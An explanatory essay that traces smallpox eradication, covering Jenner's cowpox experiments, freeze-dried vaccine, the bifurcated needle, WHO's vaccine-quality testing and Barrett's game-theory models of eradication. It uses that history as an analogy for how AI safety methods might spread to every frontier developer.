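# Smallpox eradication as a precedent for spreading AI safety methods to every frontier developer

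## Smallpox, vaccination and two kinds of public good

Smallpox killed people for at least three thousand years and is the only human disease ever eradicated. The virus now exists only in laboratory stocks. A vaccine existed from 1796, but it took 181 years to reach everyone who needed it. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in 1977, at the end of a ten-year campaign by national governments and the World Health Organization (WHO). People who work on AI safety may face a similar gap, because one company could find a way to make very capable AI systems safe while others did not use it.

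### The disease

The variola virus, which caused smallpox, infected only humans in nature. It spread mostly through prolonged face-to-face contact and occasionally through contaminated objects. One to two weeks after infection, the patient developed a fever, often with vomiting and backache, and then a rash that turned into fluid-filled blisters, densest on the face. The illness lasted about a month. Most survivors had permanent scars, and some went blind.

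The virus had two forms. Variola major, the more common, killed about 30% of the people who caught it, and a higher share of babies. Variola minor killed 1% or less. Infection with either form gave immunity to both.

In eighteenth-century Europe smallpox killed an estimated 400,000 people a year, and some estimates put deaths in the twentieth century as high as 300 million. By 1967 the rich countries were free of it, but it was still endemic in 31 countries or territories, where more than a billion people lived. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, puts the number of cases at 10 to 15 million a year. Perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people died of it in 1967. These rough figures imply a death rate between 10% and 20%, well below the 30% for variola major, presumably in part because variola minor was the usual form in Brazil, South Africa and some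 of eastern Africa.

### Jenner's experiment

Before there was a vaccine, doctors protected people by variolation, which meant scratching matter from a smallpox patient's sores into a healthy person's skin. That person usually had a mild case and was immune afterwards. Variolation killed about a tenth as often as smallpox caught naturally, but its great drawback was that a variolated person could infect others with smallpox. Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, England, noticed that variolation had no effect on some of his patients. They had previously had cowpox, a mild disease that milkers caught from infected cows.

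On 14 May 1796 Jenner deliberately infected James Phipps, a boy of about eight, with cowpox. He took matter from a sore on the hand of a dairymaid, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into two shallow cuts in the boy's arm. On the ninth day Phipps was chilly and had a headache, and on the tenth he was well. On 1 July Jenner inoculated him with fresh matter from a smallpox patient. No disease followed, either then or when Jenner repeated the test some months later.

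The test on one boy was weak evidence, but Jenner added to it in the spring of 1798, when cowpox returned to the local dairies. He passed cowpox from arm to arm through five children in succession and found that it had lost none of its effect by the fifth. His nephew Henry then gave smallpox matter to two of the children and, at the same time, to a patient who had never had cowpox. The patient came down with smallpox, which showed that the matter was active, but the children stayed well. Jenner published his results that year, and other doctors soon repeated the test on a scale that left little doubt. By 1803, doctors in Germany had vaccinated 17,000 people and checked more than 8,000 of them afterwards by variolation.

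Jenner concluded from all this in 1801 that vaccination must end in the annihilation of smallpox, "the most dreadful scourge of the human species" (quoted in Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). His prediction came true, but only after the steps below, most of which came in the last thirty years of this history.

- 1796: Jenner vaccinates James Phipps.
- 1798: Jenner publishes his findings.
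- 1801: Jenner predicts that vaccination will end smallpox.
- 1950s: The industrialised countries become free of endemic smallpox.
- 1953: WHO's first director-general proposes eradication, and several governments object that it is not feasible.
- 1958: A Soviet delegate proposes it again at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states.
- 1959: The Assembly agrees unanimously but provides very little money.
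- 1966: The Assembly votes special funds and sets a goal of ten years.
- 1 January 1967: The Intensified Programme, the WHO campaign with its own budget, begins.
- June 1970: Western and central Africa have their last cases.
- April 1971: The Americas become free of smallpox.
- 1975: Transmission stops in India, Nepal and Bangladesh, the last endemic countries of Asia.
- August 1976: Health workers contain the last outbreak in Ethiopia, but the disease returns to neighbouring Somalia.
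- 26 October 1977: The last naturally occurring case appears, in Somalia.
- 1979: A WHO commission certifies that smallpox is gone.
- May 1980: The World Health Assembly endorses that finding and declares smallpox eradicated.

### What "eradication" means

Health officials often use "elimination" and "eradication" interchangeably, and Miller and colleagues complain that some also promise to "eliminate" a disease when they only mean to make it rarer. Elimination means stopping transmission of a disease within one country or region. Eradication is elimination in every country, so that preventive measures can end. A country that has only eliminated a disease must keep up those measures, because a traveller can bring it back. The industrialised countries had no endemic smallpox from the 1950s, but cases kept arriving from abroad, so they went on paying for vaccination at home and requiring it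 of travellers.

Eradication is also all or nothing and must be worldwide, while a government can control a disease to a greater or lesser degree. Miller and colleagues count a disease as eradicated only if there are no human cases, the microbe has no animal host or other refuge in nature, and laboratories keep any remaining samples securely contained.

Neither elimination nor eradication requires everyone to be immune. A patient can infect only the susceptible people they meet. If enough people are immune, the average patient infects fewer than one other person, and the outbreak shrinks until it dies out. This indirectly protects people who were never vaccinated, an effect called herd immunity. The share of people who must be immune varies by disease.

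### Best shots and weakest links

In economics, a public good is something that everyone can enjoy once it exists and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues count disease eradication and a stable climate among the public goods that benefit the whole world. Public goods invite free riding, where people enjoy a shared benefit but leave others to pay for it. If everyone does this, too little of the good gets made.

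How serious this is depends on the way in which separate efforts combine. Economists used to assume that they simply add up, as countries' cuts in greenhouse gas emissions do. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described two other possibilities. Write xᵢ for the contribution of party i and X for the amount of the good that everybody ends up with. The three cases are then:

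- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best-shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ
- Weakest-link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ

In a best-shot situation, one person's success is enough for everyone, as when a family is looking for lost car keys. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives the example of a single country that deflects an approaching asteroid and saves every other country as well. In a weakest-link situation, the weakest member limits the whole group, as when a convoy can go no faster than its slowest ship. Hirshleifer's own example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of the sea wall. Because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes the island's protection as the minimum of the individual contributions.

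The two kinds of good give people different incentives. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook example in which two people can each pay 1 towards a good. In the weakest-link version, each receives a benefit of 2 only if both pay. With the same numbers, the good becomes a best-shot good if one payment is enough to provide it. The table shows each person's benefit minus any payment they made.

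| | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one pays | payer −1, other 0 | payer 1, other 2 |
| Neither pays | 0 each | 0 each |

With the best-shot good, each person does best when the other pays, so both have a reason not to pay. With the weakest-link good, if the other person pays, keeping the money turns a gain of 1 into 0. But someone who pays alone loses 1, so a person who doubts the other will sensibly keep the money, and two people who doubt each other can both end up with 0 although they would prefer that both pay. Economists call this a coordination game, in which each party will act if it is confident that the others will. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment and found the pattern it predicts, with free riding least common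 for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot ones.

Discovery is a best-shot good, so once Jenner had found that cowpox protects against smallpox, nobody else had to find it again. His book appeared in five other languages within three years, and by 1802 live vaccine had travelled from Vienna to Bombay. The formula holds only if the discoverer shares the discovery, as Jenner did, because a remedy that its inventor keeps secret is not a public good.

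Eradication is a weakest-link good, because one country where smallpox persists can reinfect the rest. Bangladesh (then East Pakistan) stopped transmission in 1970 but had smallpox again in 1972, when refugees came home after its war of independence. Botswana had an epidemic at about the same time, after cases arrived from South Africa. If just one of the 31 endemic countries had failed to stop transmission, every government would have had to keep vaccinating.

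Brooks objects to the island story on the grounds that an islander can wall in his whole plot, including the side that faces his neighbour, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. In Brooks's example of a square island with two owners, if one walls himself in completely and the other then walls only her own coast, they build five lengths of wall between them, where four would have protected the entire island. The rich countries of the 1950s and 1960s were much like the first owner. They could protect their own people reasonably well by vaccinating at home, without waiting for anyone else. But they could not end the need for vaccination on their own, and vaccination, like the inner wall, was an expense they would bear for as long as smallpox survived anywhere. Protection from smallpox was therefore only partly a weakest-link good, while eradication was wholly one.

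Eradication came 181 years after the discovery of vaccination, though it should have been the easy part if weakest-link goods suffer least from free riding. The likely explanation is that the theory's optimistic prediction holds only when the parties are similar. On Hirshleifer's island, if one owner wants or can afford only a low wall, the other has no reason to build his own stretch any higher. Countries, too, were very unequal. *Lessons and Benefits* attributes the long persistence of smallpox largely to governments and health services that lacked the capacity for sustained control, and to vaccinations that often failed in hot climates. Such countries were hardly free riding, so forcing them to contribute would have done little to help.

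### The same question about AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety method is an engineering technique or company practice that makes an AI system less likely to cause serious harm. Examples include training a model to refuse to help someone build a weapon and testing each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

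Finding a safety method is a best-shot public good, as finding the vaccine was, provided that the finder shares it. Using the method may be a weakest-link good. If one developer's unsafe system could do harm on a world scale, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies may do too little and rely on the efforts of others, because each company pays the full cost of its safety measures while most of the benefit goes to other people. A government that vaccinated its people at least protected them directly. It is less clear how far a developer protects itself by adopting a safety method, especially one that slows it down while its competitors keep going. Even if one company finds a method that makes advanced AI safe, the others may need some further reason to use it.

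## Why the vaccine alone did not end smallpox

Vaccination was 171 years old when the Intensified Programme began in 1967. For most of that time, the vaccine was hard to transport and to make safely, and in the tropics it had often lost its potency before it was used. Even then, most of the supply in endemic countries was too weak to rely on.

### Keeping the virus alive

Smallpox vaccine contains a live virus, and the first vaccinators could grow it only in people and cows. Cowpox was rare and unpredictable, so they usually took fluid from the sore of a recently vaccinated person and put it into the next person's arm. Carrying the vaccine on a long voyage therefore required people who had never had smallpox or cowpox. When Charles IV of Spain sent vaccine to his colonies in 1803, the Balmis-Salvany expedition took 20 orphans and vaccinated them one after another to keep the virus alive.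 The expedition carried vaccine to Spanish America, the Philippines and China.

Doctors also dried vaccine on threads, glass slides and ivory points. This often worked, because the virus is unusually tough. But *Early Efforts at Control*, the chapter on these years in WHO's official history, reports that Jenner could not get live vaccine to India by way of the Cape, and that many shipments from Batavia (now Jakarta) to Japan arrived inactive.

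Arm-to-arm vaccination could pass on other diseases. In 1861, at Rivalta in Italy, 63 children received material from a child with unrecognised syphilis. Forty-four of them caught it and several died. Producers in Naples already grew vaccine on the skin of calves, which avoided this danger and yielded much more vaccine, and other countries copied them after a medical congress at Lyon in 1864. Britain did not ban arm-to-arm transfer by its public vaccinators until 1898. At some point in the nineteenth century, for reasons nobody knows, the virus in most producers' vaccine changed from cowpox to a related virus called vaccinia, which also protected people well.

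Jenner wrongly believed until his death that a single vaccination protected for life. In Sweden, where vaccination began late in 1801, smallpox deaths fell over the next two decades from an eighteenth-century level of at least 600 per million people a year to fewer than ten. Then epidemics came back, at about a tenth of their old size. The answer was to vaccinate people again, which the German state of Württemberg began doing in 1829, but this required a health service to reach the same person more than once.

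### Heat and thin health services

Nineteenth-century producers learned to suspend calf vaccine in glycerol, a liquid that slowly killed the bacteria from the animal's skin. Europe and North America eliminated smallpox with this liquid vaccine. But above freezing, glycerol also inactivates the vaccine virus, and faster as the temperature rises. Without refrigeration, the vaccine lasted only a few days.

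Vaccinators could tell whether a vaccination had worked, or "taken", by looking for the typical sore. *Developments in Vaccination and Control Between 1900 and 1966*, another chapter of the official history, quotes a complaint from Africa in 1919 that even the best vaccine took in only 7–20% of people vaccinated for the first time. In Peru, health workers carried kerosene refrigerators by mule to keep their vaccine cold.

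Weak vaccine could also mislead people. Someone who is still immune may show no reaction to a second vaccination, so vaccinators often took the absence of a sore as proof of immunity. In 1964 a WHO expert committee warned that weak vaccine could work on a first vaccination but fail on a repeat, which left people wrongly believing they were protected. The committee thought this partly explained why smallpox persisted in some countries that vaccinated regularly.

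Most people in the endemic countries had no effective vaccination. Clinics and hospitals were set up to treat patients who came to them, and according to *Lessons and Benefits*, those patients were usually the better educated. Few health workers had learned to plan a service for a whole population. A vaccine that needed constant cold and repeated visits was therefore least useful where there was the most smallpox. Halfdan Mahler, then WHO's director-general, wrote in the foreword to Fenner, Henderson and colleagues' complete history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), that the disease had continued "almost unabated" in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

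### Drying the vaccine

Dried virus survives heat much better than virus in liquid. By 1919 the researchers Wurtz and Camus, in Paris, had produced a freeze-dried vaccine by freezing the material and then putting it under a vacuum, where the ice turned directly into vapour. Between 1920 and 1940 the Vaccine Institute in Paris sent about 10 million doses a year to France's African colonies. In Batavia, Otten (1927) used a simpler method, drying vaccine from water buffaloes over sulphuric acid without freezing it. After a year at 37 °C, most of his batches still worked in at least three-quarters of first vaccinations. His vaccine helped the Dutch East Indies eliminate smallpox in 1937, although the disease later returned.

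Dried vaccine helped where people used it. When the campaign reached western Africa in 1967, smallpox was less of a problem in the former French colonies than in their neighbours, and the official history partly credits the French vaccine. But few other countries adopted either the French vaccine or Otten's. Otten's batches varied widely and often contained many bacteria, and his method did not suit large-scale production.

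Leslie Collier solved most of these problems at the Lister Institute, a vaccine laboratory in Elstree, England. In 1948 the institute's director asked Collier, then a graduate student, for a vaccine that would survive the tropics. It had to keep its strength for at least a month at 37 °C, be cheap to make in quantity, and be simple enough that a vaccinator with little training could mix it with fluid in the field.

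Freeze-drying looked promising, but producers had to add phenol, a disinfectant, before drying to kill bacteria that would otherwise have been preserved with the virus. Phenol at that strength did not harm the virus in liquid, but during rapid cooling it came out of solution and collected in concentrations that killed the virus. Collier found that adding 5% peptone, a cheap protein product, prevented this. Peptone also preserved the vaccine's strength better than the many other additives he tried. He had the process ready for full production by 1953. *The Development of a Stable Smallpox Vaccine* (Collier, 1955) reported that sheep vaccine dried from the frozen state kept better at 22 °C and 37 °C than liquid preparations did.

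WHO then arranged a comparison with a freeze-dried vaccine from Michigan, the best of four in an earlier trial. The tests included vaccinating members of the Royal Air Force. Collier's vaccine still took every time after 64 weeks at 37 °C or even 45 °C. The Michigan vaccine took in 72% of people after 16 weeks at 37 °C, and in only 10% after 32 weeks.

### Getting it into the skin

A vaccinator in the 1950s usually put a drop of vaccine on the skin with a glass rod, then scratched or pressed it in with a needle or lancet. This method was slow and used about 0.01 ml of vaccine per person.

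The jet injector needed no needle. A piston, cocked with a foot pump, forced a measured dose through a tiny hole at high pressure. Doctors had used such devices since 1947, but the injectors drove vaccine under the skin, and smallpox vaccine has to go into it. In 1962 Aaron Ismach of the US Army designed a nozzle that put the vaccine at the right depth. In a 1965 trial in the Brazilian territory of Amapá, a team of five with jet injectors vaccinated 1,335 people in six hours, or 44.5 per worker-hour. In another town, 38 workers using the older method vaccinated 911 people in three hours, or 8 per worker-hour. But the older method reached 90% of its town, compared with 79% for the jet injectors, because its vaccinators went from house to house while the jet team relied mainly on people coming to a collecting point.

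Vaccinators used jet injectors for much of the early work in Brazil, western and central Africa, and Zaire. But the injectors were hard to maintain and repair, and a far simpler tool soon became more widely used elsewhere.

Benjamin Rubin, of Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia, was looking for a better way to move vaccine from the vial to the skin. He had the loop of a sewing needle's eye ground down until only two prongs were left. When a vaccinator dipped this bifurcated needle into the vaccine, a small drop stayed between the prongs. Wyeth patented the needle in 1965 but waived its royalties on needles made for WHO.

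Donald Henderson, who ran WHO's smallpox unit, and his colleague Isao Arita worked out a new way to use the bifurcated needle. The vaccinator held it at right angles to the arm and jabbed the skin 15 times in a spot about 5 mm across. The flat prongs kept the needle from going too deep. In trials in Egypt, Kenya and Liberia, 98–100% of first vaccinations succeeded. A villager could learn the procedure in 10 to 15 minutes, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the official history's account of how WHO ran the campaign.

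The needle picked up only 0.0025 ml of vaccine, so the same supply could in principle protect four times as many people. In practice the increase was closer to double, because vaccinators had to throw away whatever was left in an opened container at the end of the day. WHO also had the needles made shorter, to save steel, and harder, so they could be reused. In Egypt, one needle was used to vaccinate 172 people, passed through a flame after each one, without becoming less effective. The needles cost $5 per thousand, and by 1970 the whole campaign was using them.

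### The 1967 survey

When the Intensified Programme began, its planners expected little trouble finding enough good vaccine. Many endemic countries made their own, and others received it from abroad, chiefly from the Soviet Union. WHO had tested the vaccine that governments donated through it, but this was less than 2% of what the endemic countries needed. WHO believed it had no authority over vaccine that one government gave directly to another or that a country made for itself.

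In February 1967 Arita's team wrote to 77 laboratories in 52 countries, and 59 replied. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter Arita drafted, gives the results. Laboratories measure a vaccine's strength by putting diluted vaccine on a chick embryo's membrane and counting the spots, or pocks, that grow there. WHO's standard was 100 million pock-forming units per millilitre, both in fresh vaccine and after four weeks at 37 °C. At that strength, fewer than one in a thousand first vaccinations should fail.

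Only 31 of the 59 laboratories reported that their last three batches had all been strong enough when fresh, and only 16 reported that all three had passed the heat test. Fifteen gave no heat results, probably because they had never done the test. The laboratories produced these figures themselves, some with crude methods. Many tested their vaccine's strength by vaccinating ten children and counting how many of the vaccinations took.

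Independent tests had similarly poor results. The Dutch National Institute of Public Health at Bilthoven checked 35 batches that producers had proposed for the campaign, and 22 failed, including some from industrialised countries. WHO estimated that at most 10% of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met its standard. That is well below the 37% of tested batches that passed, presumably because producers submitted vaccine they expected to pass.

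### Bringing producers up to standard

WHO would normally have sent an expert to each failing laboratory, but at least 20 producers were supplying poor vaccine and very few people knew enough to help them. Henderson and Arita decided that a manual would work faster. In March 1968 they brought together specialists from laboratories in Toronto, Moscow, Bilthoven, Prague and Philadelphia, who compared their methods and visited two of the largest producers.

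The Lister Institute, which had the best technology, refused to let the group visit because it funded some of its research by selling vaccine and feared for its trade secrets. But its director let Colin Kaplan, the head of its vaccine department, act as a consultant, and the working paper Kaplan helped write for the meeting drew mainly on the Institute's methods. The resulting manual described the simplest workable procedure for every stage. It kept to growing the virus on animal skin, a method producers in poor countries already knew, although using eggs or cell cultures would have been cleaner. WHO never formally published the manual but sent it to every interested laboratory.

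A manual could not help a laboratory that started with bad material. Producers made vaccine by infecting animals with a stock called seed virus, and many of their stocks were weak, contaminated or of unknown origin. The laboratory in Bilthoven therefore prepared a large batch of reliable seed virus and gave it to any producer who asked. It also supplied vaccine samples of known strength so that producers could check their own measurements. During the programme, 15 consultants visited more than 20 laboratories to help them adapt the methods to local conditions.

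Two reference laboratories did the independent testing, with Bilthoven serving the world and the Connaught Laboratories in Toronto serving the Americas. From 1968 WHO asked everyone who donated vaccine, or made it for a national campaign, to send in samples regularly. When a producer's result differed from Bilthoven's, WHO repeated the test and looked for the cause. Sometimes the cause was a small difference in method. Using an egg one day younger than the standard 12 days, for example, could make a vaccine look four times weaker than it was. Without an agreed method, laboratories could disagree about whether the same batch passed.

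The heat test was the slowest step, because the vaccine had to sit at 37 °C for four weeks. In 1969 Arita and the Bilthoven laboratory put 139 batches through both this test and a quicker one, an hour at 100 °C. Every batch that started with more than about 320 million units per millilitre and still had more than about 32 million after boiling also passed the four-week test. Bilthoven could therefore accept such batches without the longer test. The quick test sometimes rejected good vaccine, so any batch that failed it went on to the slow one. Vaccine from Bangladesh and Iran nearly always failed the quick test but usually passed the slow one, so Bilthoven stopped boiling it. Of the 337 batches that went through the quick test up to 1972, about two-thirds needed no further heat test.

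The two laboratories passed 36% of the batches they received in 1967, 78% in 1969 and 94% in 1973. By 1971 the endemic regions were making about 250 million doses a year, and *The Intensified Programme* states that all the vaccine in national programmes met the international standard except in Brazil. Testing was still necessary, because 15% of the 180 batches that the reference laboratories tested that year, from 41 producers, failed. Batches from Switzerland and the Soviet Union, both major donors, also failed occasionally.

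Some countries never managed to make good vaccine. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire gave up after poor test results, and Pakistan came to rely largely on vaccine from Iran. The manual advised small countries not to try, because a country with fewer than 10 million people would need only a few months' production a year.

### Was the vaccine discovered only once?

Nobody had to repeat Jenner's discovery, but the campaign used a very different vaccine from the one he gave to James Phipps. It contained another virus, grown on animals, freeze-dried with peptone and delivered with a forked needle. *Development of a stable smallpox vaccine*, a commentary on Collier's paper, reports that Henderson named three developments that prepared the way for eradication: growing vaccine in animals, adding glycerol and Collier's freeze-drying. It adds that Collier's method became the campaign's standard method.

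These inventions were best-shot goods too. Making the vaccine well was different, because each producer had to get it right in batch after batch. Still, a laboratory that made bad vaccine did not have to hold back the whole campaign the way a country that failed to stop transmission would have, because its government could use someone else's vaccine, as Pakistan's did. The government first had to know that its own vaccine was bad, and a common test made that possible.

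Not every region needed a better vaccine. Europe and North America had eliminated smallpox with liquid vaccine. Brazil's health workers took care to keep their vaccine cold, so the country was able to stop transmission in 1971 even though the vaccine often failed the heat test. The later inventions made vaccination easier for health services with fewer capabilities, which mattered most in the poorest countries.

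The lack of a production process and standards cannot explain the whole delay in ending smallpox. Collier's freeze-drying process was ready for full production in 1953, and WHO set its first standards for smallpox vaccine in 1958. Yet in 1967 most of the vaccine in use in the endemic countries still fell short of WHO's standard, and nobody had checked until then.

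## What each country stood to gain from eradication

A government with good vaccine still had to decide whether stopping smallpox was worth the money and effort. That depended partly on what the disease was costing the country and partly on what other governments did. Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, studied this decision in a series of papers beginning in 2003. His theory explains why eradication was worth so much to nearly everyone, but it explains less well why the campaign was so short of money.

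### The share of people who must be immune

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two more, then four, then eight. Theophil Lotz made this calculation for smallpox in the late nineteenth century, as Nishiura, Brockmann and Eichner (2008) describe in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*. If half the population is immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and the outbreak stops growing.

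More generally, let p be the immune share of the population. If people mix at random, a share 1 − p of the people a patient meets can catch the disease, so each patient infects (1 − p)R0 others on average. The disease dies out when this number is below one:

- (1 − p)R0 < 1
- 1 − p < 1/R0
- p > 1 − 1/R0

Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives the critical vaccination coverage as p_c = 1 − 1/R0, which is 80% for an R0 of 5. At 70% coverage, each patient would infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would grow. At 90%, each would infect 0.5 and the outbreak would halve with every round of infection.

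Nishiura and colleagues collected published estimates of R0 for smallpox. The last column below applies the formula to each of them.

| Basis of the estimate | R0 | Critical coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Abakaliki, Nigeria, 1967, assuming nobody was immune at the start | 1.1 | 9% |
| Outbreaks in Europe and the US, 18th–20th centuries | 3.5–6.0 | 71–83% |
| Worked back from a proposed vaccination target | 5.0 | 80% |
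| Paris, 17th century | 6.7 | 85% |
| Abakaliki again, allowing for people already immune | 6.9 | 86% |

The estimate of 1.1 is far too low because the model treated everyone in Abakaliki as susceptible, when some people were already immune and their immunity slowed the outbreak. The later analysis of the same outbreak corrected this and got 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.1, which corresponds to a critical coverage of 78% to 90%. The value of 5.0 comes from a vaccination target, not a measurement, so it cannot show that the target was right. A more recent review, *Atypical and Unique Transmission of Monkeypox Virus during the 2022 Outbreak*, reports that estimates for smallpox converge on about 4 to 6. Eighty per cent is therefore a reasonable round number, though perhaps a little low.

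People do not mix at random. Smallpox spread more easily within households than between them, and it was harder to eliminate on the crowded Indian subcontinent than in Africa. Barrett sets this aside and gives every country the same R0. The formula also counts people who are immune, and vaccination does not always produce immunity. If the vaccine works in 90% of people, a country must vaccinate 89% of its population to make 80% immune. If it works in fewer than 80%, even vaccinating everyone would fall short, unless enough people were already immune from having had smallpox. The weak vaccine of 1967 may well have put some countries in this position.

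### Why vaccination stops short

If people decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated, coverage will not reach the critical level. In Barrett's model, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection is proportional to the gap between critical and actual coverage, p_c − p. As coverage rises, this risk falls towards zero, but the time, money and side effects involved in a vaccination stay the same. At some point before the gap closes, the next person will decide not to bother. The side effects of smallpox vaccination could be serious. In 1968, when the US no longer had any smallpox, 14.2 million vaccinations there left 8,024 people needing medical attention for complications, according to *Lessons and Benefits*. Of these, 238 went to hospital and nine died.

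Governments can pay for or require more vaccination, but they too have a reason to stop early. When neighbouring countries vaccinate more, fewer infected travellers arrive, so a government can cut its own programme without increasing its country's risk. If every government does this, they all vaccinate less than would be best for them as a group.

Eradication changes the calculation because it brings the costs to an end. If a country with no foreign contacts holds vaccination coverage at 78% when the critical level is 80%, it pays for vaccination every year and still has some smallpox. With a little more effort for a while, it would have none and could stop vaccinating. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, concludes that if eradication is feasible, holding a disease at a very low level indefinitely is never the best policy for the world. It is better either to accept looser control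 or to eradicate the disease. The rich countries of 1967 had already paid to eliminate smallpox at home and were still paying to keep it out, so they had the most obvious reason to want it eliminated everywhere else.

Barrett also questions epidemiologists' preference for eradicating diseases with a low R0, which require fewer people to be immune. A disease with a high R0 does more harm if it continues, and in Barrett's model this outweighs the need to immunise more people. That result depends on every extra person costing the same to vaccinate. In practice, the last few per cent often cost more to reach because they live in remote places or move around a lot, so smallpox's fairly low R0 was probably a bigger advantage than the model allows. Measles has an R0 more than twice polio's, which is about 6, so over 90% of people must be vaccinated to stop measles spreading.

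### Why only the lowest coverage counts

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the immune shares of the n countries where a disease is endemic. Barrett's condition for eradication is:

min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ p_c

Suppose that there are ten countries of equal size, and nine make everyone immune while the other stops at 50%. Average coverage is 95%, well above 80%, but smallpox continues in the last country because infected people there mostly meet others from the same country. The other nine cannot make up for this by vaccinating more of their own people, and they have to keep vaccinating. The global average would be enough only if people mixed as freely across borders as within them.

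This makes eradication a weakest-link good, but a stricter one than Hirshleifer's sea wall. Any increase in the height of the wall's lowest stretch keeps out a little more water, whereas raising the lowest vaccination coverage from 50% to 70% prevents many cases but does not end transmission, so no country gets the saving from stopping vaccination.

### Two games with ten countries

Barrett describes four possible situations. In the first, eradication costs the world more than it is worth, so nobody should attempt it. In the second, it is so valuable that every country eliminates the disease whatever the others do. Neither of these needs much diplomacy. In the third, eradication is a coordination game, where each country will eliminate the disease if all the others do. In the fourth, the last country has no reason to eliminate the disease even after all the others have done so.

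An invented example shows how the last two differ. Ten countries have smallpox, and each can eliminate it for a single payment of 30. For simplicity, assume that no country saves anything until all ten have done so, after which each saves 5 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, that saving is worth 5/0.05 = 100 today, because 100 in the bank at 5% interest would pay 5 a year forever.

If the other nine eliminate smallpox, the tenth gains 100 − 30 = 70 by doing the same. If even one of the others fails, a country that went ahead loses 30. So no country can do better by changing course alone when all ten eliminate smallpox, or when none does. Game theorists call these two outcomes Nash equilibria. Every country prefers eradication, so nobody has to force them to take part, but each has to trust the others to eliminate the disease too.

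How much trust this takes depends on the number of countries. A country that cares only about its average gain should go ahead if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all nine others will finish. If the nine succeed or fail independently, each must be about 87% likely to finish for the chance to be that high. With the 31 endemic countries of 1967, each of the other 30 would have to be about 96% likely to finish, so one doubtful government could be enough to discourage the rest.

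In the early 1960s, some countries may have held back because they doubted that others would act. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a comparison of smallpox with malaria, describes a WHO conference in 1960 that urged the endemic countries to run their campaigns at the same time. Some acted, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. More joined after 1967, when WHO could offer special funds, even where the sums were small. In a coordination game, a small payment can have more effect than its size suggests because it is also evidence that the others are serious. But this history is also consistent with countries having had little to gain.

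That case arises in the example if the tenth country has only the mild form of smallpox, so that eradication would save it 1 a year instead of 5. This saving is worth 1/0.05 = 20, but elimination still costs 30, so the tenth country would lose 10 by joining the other nine even after they have finished. More trust would not help, since the others have already done all they can at home. But the nine would gain 9 × 100 = 900 if the tenth country eliminated smallpox, and its loss of 10 is about 1% of that.

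In general, let Cᵢ be the last country's cost of elimination, Sᵢ its yearly saving after eradication and r the discount rate. The problem arises when:

Sᵢ/r < Cᵢ < (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/r

The last country's own saving is then too small to justify the cost, but the combined savings of all the countries more than justify it. Barrett adds that the other countries' success protects the last country from imported cases, which further reduces its incentive to eliminate the disease. This effect is probably small in a country with many cases of its own. The larger problem is that its government has no reason to count the 900 that would go to other people.

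Barrett calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma if every country would refuse to be the last to finish. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. He concludes that solving it would take enforcement, and WHO has no power to punish a member state. But countries that gain a great deal can pay one that gains little. In the example, the nine could give slightly more than 1 each, or any one of them could pay the whole 10 and still be 90 better off.

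Each country would gain even more if another paid, so all nine may wait, as with any best-shot good. While they wait, each loses 5 a year to smallpox, and after two years it has lost as much as the entire bill it hoped to avoid.

### Real countries

From late 1975, Ethiopia was the last country where smallpox was endemic, and its smallpox was the mild form, variola minor. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the final stages of eliminating diseases, famine was a much bigger problem there. *Lessons and Benefits* reports that smallpox also ranked low among the health problems of the other countries where variola minor was the usual form. These governments had people dying of other things, so giving smallpox a low priority was not obviously selfish or short-sighted.

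India had far more to gain. Barrett puts its benefit at about $150 million a year, mostly from avoided infections, while the campaign cost it only about $17 million a year. It therefore had good reason to eliminate smallpox whatever other countries did. It tried to do so alone and failed because it lacked technical and managerial expertise. Neither of the two games describes a country that wants to eliminate the disease but cannot. Outside money can help such a country too, but it has to provide skills and organisation rather than a reason to take part.

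The 2003 model leaves all this out because it treats every country as the same. In the model, either all countries eliminate a disease or none does, which does not fit the split between rich and poor countries in 1967. Barrett's 2004 paper allows for differences between countries and is the more useful guide to what happened. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* (Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015) reviewed 43 economic studies covering many diseases and also found that a country's incentives do not always match the global good.

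### What smallpox cost

*Lessons and Benefits* estimates that smallpox cost the world more than $1,350 million in 1967. The table shows where the estimate comes from.

| | Yearly cost, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Developing countries: vaccination | 50 |
| Developing countries: care of patients | over 20 |
| Developing countries: production lost through deaths | over 1,000 |
| United States | 150 |
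| Other industrialised countries | about 200 |

The figures for developing countries are rough. The history assumes that 20% of 2.5 billion people were vaccinated each year, at 10 cents per vaccination. The cost of care, an average of $2.85 per patient, comes from an Indian study. The same study valued each death at about $825, which is what the person would have produced over a lifetime minus what they would have consumed. The history applies a similar value to perhaps 1.5 million deaths worldwide.

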